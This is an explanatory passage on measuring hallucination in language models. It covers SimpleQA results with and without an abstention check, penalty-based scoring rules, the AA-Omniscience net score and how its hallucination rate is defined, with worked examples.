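Without a stated rule, the check removed many errors but also some right answers. In per cent of the SimpleQA questions (the wrong shares follow from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1):

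| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

With the check, GPT-5's rate of wrong answers fell by 30 points, while its rate of right answers fell by only 7. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check because it lowered the rate of right answers.

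The researchers then added a scoring rule to each question, such as 50% credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 1 point. This alone improved the models' scores at that penalty, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. The check raised them further, to 0.30 and 0.26. Under a rule that counted only right answers, the researchers had the check choose the better of the two answers instead of allowing abstentions, and each model's accuracy rose by one or two points. With a stated rule, the check helped at every penalty, but partly because the researchers had changed what it did.

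The models generally abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. At a penalty of 9, the rule made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, but a score below zero means that fewer than 90% of the answers given were right. At a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% were right.

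Stating a rule also makes the test less like ordinary use. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so a model would still have to judge how much an error matters. For example, a wrong weight limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

### Current scores

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark that does penalise wrong guesses. Its questions cover business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from -100 to 100, and abstentions count as 0. This is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting 1 for a wrong one, so a model improves its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely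 to be right.

Only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting now leads the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but because the new one is harder, the improvement is probably at least as large as it looks.

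The benchmark's hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is not the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, nor the share of its answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis defines it as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Two invented models, each with 100 questions and no partly right answers, show the difference:

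| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate (%) | Share of given answers that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60 | 13 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 83 | 8 | 41 |

Model B has by far the lower hallucination rate, but its answers are three times as likely to be wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model available, resembles model A. Its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong and the other 9% were abstentions or partly right answers. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly 57% of the time, which is its hallucination rate.

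Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at its "Medium" setting and Gemini 4 Argon at "High", have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. So a current model can avoid giving a wrong answer on nearly all the questions it doesn't get right. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%. Its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it can hold far fewer facts than the leading models.
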